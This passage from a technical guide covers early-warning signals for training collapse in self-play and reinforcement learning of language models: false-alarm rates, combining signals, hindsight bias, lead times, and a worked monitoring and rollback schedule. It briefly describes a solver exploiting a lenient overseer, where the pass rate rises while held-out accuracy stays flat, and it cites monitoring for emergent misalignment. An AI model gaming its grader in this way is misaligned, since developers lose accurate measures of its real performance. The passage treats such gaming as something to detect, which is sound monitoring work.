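The healthy runs also need to change as much as the monitored run. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested a monitor that learned the normal ranges of general statistics. Its structural statistics triggered an alarm in 94% of changed cases where a program failed, but also in 71% of those where it still worked. The rate was only 2.6% on unchanged episodes. A self-play run is always changing, so thresholds based on a frozen model would go off constantly. The monitor's count of successes was more selective, triggering alarms in 65% of the failures and 10% of the working cases.

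Requiring several high readings in a row also reduces false alarms, but it delays the alarm. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sounds an alarm only when its score has stayed above the threshold for three consecutive frames. Wang evaluated agents every five steps, so waiting for three readings would add ten steps and reduce the shortest lead to three steps.

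### Combining signals

Developers can require all the signals to cross their thresholds before acting, as Wang did, or act when any one of them does. Suppose two signals each detect 95% of collapses and go off in 20% of healthy runs. If they are independent, requiring both gives a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Acting when either one goes off gives 99.8% and 36%.

An alarm that requires every signal has to wait for the slowest one, and it misses any collapse that lacks one of them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe such a collapse in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, reward kept rising while the probability the model assigned to its own correct answers slowly fell. After step 120, that probability dropped sharply and the gradients exploded.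 Entropy rose before the collapse and response length barely changed, so Wang's rule, which requires falling entropy and long episodes, would not have raised an alarm.

Deng and colleagues trace this to wrong answers that begin with a correct search. By step 140, the first search was correct in about 60% of wrong answers. GRPO lowers the probability of every action in a wrong answer, including the correct search, so correct answers that start the same way also become less likely.

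A practical compromise is to write one rule that combines signals for each kind of collapse, and to act if any rule goes off. For example, a rule for a lenient overseer could require a rising pass rate and flat held-out accuracy, while a rule for exploding updates could require rising entropy and a rising gradient norm. Each rule adds false alarms, so the calibration on whole healthy runs should cover all the rules together.

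### Signals chosen by looking back

Developers often look for warning signs by studying runs that collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) used simulated animal populations to show how this can mislead. The simulated environment did not get worse over time, but 266 populations died out by chance. Boettiger and Hastings calculated two popular warning signals for only these 266, the variance of the population size and its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. Both were more likely to trend upwards than in the full set of simulations.

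The signals hadn't detected any underlying decline. A population can die out by chance only if it moves far from its normal size in a quick series of steps, and such a series raises both measures. Many other populations start to move away in the same way but then return to normal, so at the time of the forecast, a population that showed the signal was still unlikely to die out.

The fallacy in the title is confusing the probability of the signal given a collapse with the probability of a collapse given the signal. A developer might find that entropy fell before each of ten collapses in training. To judge the alarm's value, the developer also needs to count how often entropy fell in healthy runs.

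The danger grows with the number of metrics logged. If a metric is equally likely to drift up or down, it has a 1 in 16 chance of moving in the suspected direction before each of four collapses. With 20 independent metrics, there is a 72% chance that at least one will do so by luck. Wang at least partly protects against this by testing on separate runs.

Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments that keep every run, whatever its outcome. For self-play, that means running the same configuration with several random seeds and scoring the frozen rule on every resulting run.

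Later work on such signals suggests that some false alarms and missed collapses will remain. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a sudden transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that the usual signals can be absent before a collapse in fairly simple ecological models. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance. These results concern variance and autocorrelation in natural systems, so they don't transfer directly to training metrics. But in Wang's 8-billion-parameter experiments, two runs that collapsed differed from the best run only in their random seed, which suggests that chance can matter in training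 too.

### Lead times in other kinds of training

A high detection rate doesn't guarantee any lead time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studied alarms for loops of repeated text within a single response. On Mistral, the detectors caught 99% of failures, but the typical first alarm came after the loop began. On two other models, it came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tried to predict when a model's rate of misaligned answers would pass 6%. Four alarms came early, 16 came at the crossing and four came late, so the median lead was zero steps.

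**Gradient alignment.** *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a slightly outdated copy of the model, replaced every S updates, generates the answers. The paper tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of successive updates. It is near zero when the gradients are unrelated and near one when they point the same way.

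Alignment stayed high through much of the fastest collapses. But with S = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, alignment for all three random seeds first fell to the level seen in stable runs and rose only near the collapse, after about 320 updates. A long period of low alignment is therefore not evidence that a run is stable. Alignment also rose briefly at the start of some stable runs, so an early rise can be a false alarm.

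A different result from the same study could give much more notice. In the Llama runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse followed a simple rule:

updates before collapse = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / learning rate

This gives 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 320 at 10⁻⁷. Short runs at high learning rates could help developers estimate when a slower run would fail if it were unstable. Developers have to measure the constant for each setup, and it was twice as large for Qwen3-8B. The formula doesn't apply to stable runs. At S = 32, a run with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ didn't collapse in about 1,400 updates, although the formula would give 400.

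**Entropy in recursive training.** In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on text written by their own earlier versions. Zhang counted it as a warning when entropy, measured on a fixed set of texts, fell to less than half its starting value. A run had collapsed when perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose to more than five times its lowest value and stayed there. The warning came before the collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations.

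Here too, the lead depends on the definition of collapse. In a further run with GPT-2, entropy first fell below half in generation 4, and perplexity passed five times its lowest value in generation 7, a lead of three generations. But perplexity had already risen from 23.0 to 50.1 by generation 4, so anyone plotting it would have seen the damage at the same time as the alarm.

All five main runs collapsed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often false alarms occur. Another GPT-2 run, which mixed in 10% real text, did have a false alarm. Its entropy fell from 3.48 to 1.69, just below half, by generation 2, but its perplexity rose only slightly, from 30.9 to 34.0, and then fell to 29.7.

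Zhang also measured how repair gets harder in later generations. After a small amount of retraining with 0.5% real text, perplexity was 57.3 for a checkpoint from generation 4 and 123.9 for one from generation 8. Four times as much training, with 10% real text, brought perplexity to between about 37 and 41 for every checkpoint tested. Unlike Wang's collapsed agents, these models could still recover, but late repair needed more real data and compute.

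Acting on the signal did not clearly beat using a fixed share of model-written text. Zhang used the signal to reduce that share, which prevented collapse and gave a final perplexity of 11.9. Keeping the share at 27%, the adaptive method's average, gave 10.9. Developers wouldn't know the right share in advance, but a cautious fixed setting is a fair comparison for any alarm.

**Reward polarization.** *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop closer to overseer training. The model researches a question, writes a checklist for judging answers to it, and then trains on the resulting scores. In this loop, the rewards polarize one iteration before collapse. Each iteration trains the model on 1,000 tasks for five epochs, so the warning is useful only if developers review the rewards between iterations.

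The loop also shows why one bad iteration is not enough to justify a rollback. The first round of self-written checklists improved the model's reasoning but made it worse at research tasks. Later rounds corrected the imbalance, and the third produced the best overall performance.

Lead times measured in steps, generations and iterations are not directly comparable. It is more useful to compare each lead time with the time developers need to respond.

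### A worked monitoring schedule

Suppose a proposer, a solver and an overseer train together for 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 25 steps. The quantities below are reasonable starting points for a run of this size, but they are not established standards.

| When | What to log or test |
|---|---|
| Every step | All-pass and all-fail shares, counted before any filtering |
| Every step | Entropy and response length for each role, and the gradient norm |
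| Every step | Share of answers that are cut off or unreadable, and share of proposed tasks that are invalid |
| Every step | The overseer's pass rate, and how much each part of the reward contributes to the spread within groups |
| Every 25 steps | Held-out accuracy on 500 fixed tasks, with the result for each task |
| Every 25 steps | The current solver on a saved batch of tasks, and a frozen early solver on new tasks |
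| Every 100 steps | TPR and FPR of the current and early overseers on 200 newly labelled answers |
| Every 100 steps | pass@16 on held-out tasks, and the variety of 200 valid new tasks |
| Every 250 steps | Best-response agents, matches between distant checkpoints, and a reading of 50 tasks and answers |

Wang's study shows why to log each part of the reward separately. Its logs recorded only batch averages, but a prediction reward that averages close to zero can still account for nearly all the differences in reward within a group.

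The developers write down the thresholds before training starts. When a rule based on the logs goes off, they take these steps:

1. Pause training and save the current weights.
2. Test the current checkpoint and the best earlier one on a reserve set of 500 labelled tasks. This set should play no part in choosing the best checkpoint.
3. Compare the two checkpoints task by task. Treat the alarm as confirmed if accuracy has fallen by more than two standard errors.
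4. Find the cause, using the checks in the next table.
5. If the fall is confirmed, return to a checkpoint from before the earliest signal began to move, and repair the cause before restarting.
6. If it isn't confirmed, resume training and run the held-out test every ten steps for the next 50.

For example, suppose an alarm goes off at step 410. On the reserve set, the model now solves 20 tasks that it failed at the best checkpoint and fails 50 that it used to solve. Accuracy has fallen by 6 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which confirms the alarm. If all-fail groups began to increase at step 340, the checkpoint from step 325 is a better place to restart than the one from step 400.

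The routine test every 25 steps needs a stricter threshold because it runs 40 times. If the tests were independent, a threshold of two standard errors would give a healthy run about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would reduce that chance to about 5%.

The held-out test is the check to require before a rollback, but the cause determines the repair:

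| What set off the alarm | Check that helps to find the cause |
|---|---|
| Pass rate rises while held-out accuracy is flat | The early overseer on new labelled answers, and the current overseer on old ones |
| More all-pass or all-fail groups | Independent grading, then the frozen solver on the new tasks |
| Entropy falls | pass@16 and solve rates on the saved tasks |
| Entropy and gradient norm rise | The share of unreadable answers, and the probability that the model gives to known correct answers |
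| Tasks become repetitive | The frozen solver on successive tasks of the most common type |
| New best-response agents win more | A second agent with a different starting point, and the frozen policy's own reward |

An overseer can fail before held-out accuracy falls. If its false-positive rate on new labelled answers has clearly risen because the overseer's grading has changed, the developers should keep training paused until they have repaired or replaced the overseer. They may not need to roll back the solver. For tasks without correct answers, a reference evaluator that had no role in training can replace the reserve set.

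The schedule also has to fit the likely lead time. If developers check a signal every 25 steps, wait for two readings in a row, and let training continue for ten steps while they run the confirming test, they could take 60 steps to respond. That is longer than two of the three leads Wang measured. Checking the logs at every step and pausing as soon as an alarm goes off removes most of this delay.

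Old checkpoints should stay available for longer than the longest expected delay between cause and damage. When Pu and colleagues opened a 5% leak in the filter, the harm took at least 250 steps to appear. Keeping only the last five checkpoints would have covered 125 steps, so all five would have come from after the leak.

A restarted run needs monitoring well past the point where the first one failed, because a lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it, as Song and colleagues found. If a run collapsed at step 320 and the developers halved its learning rate, the formula from Song and colleagues would put the next collapse at around step 640. Good results at step 400 would therefore not show that the repair had worked.
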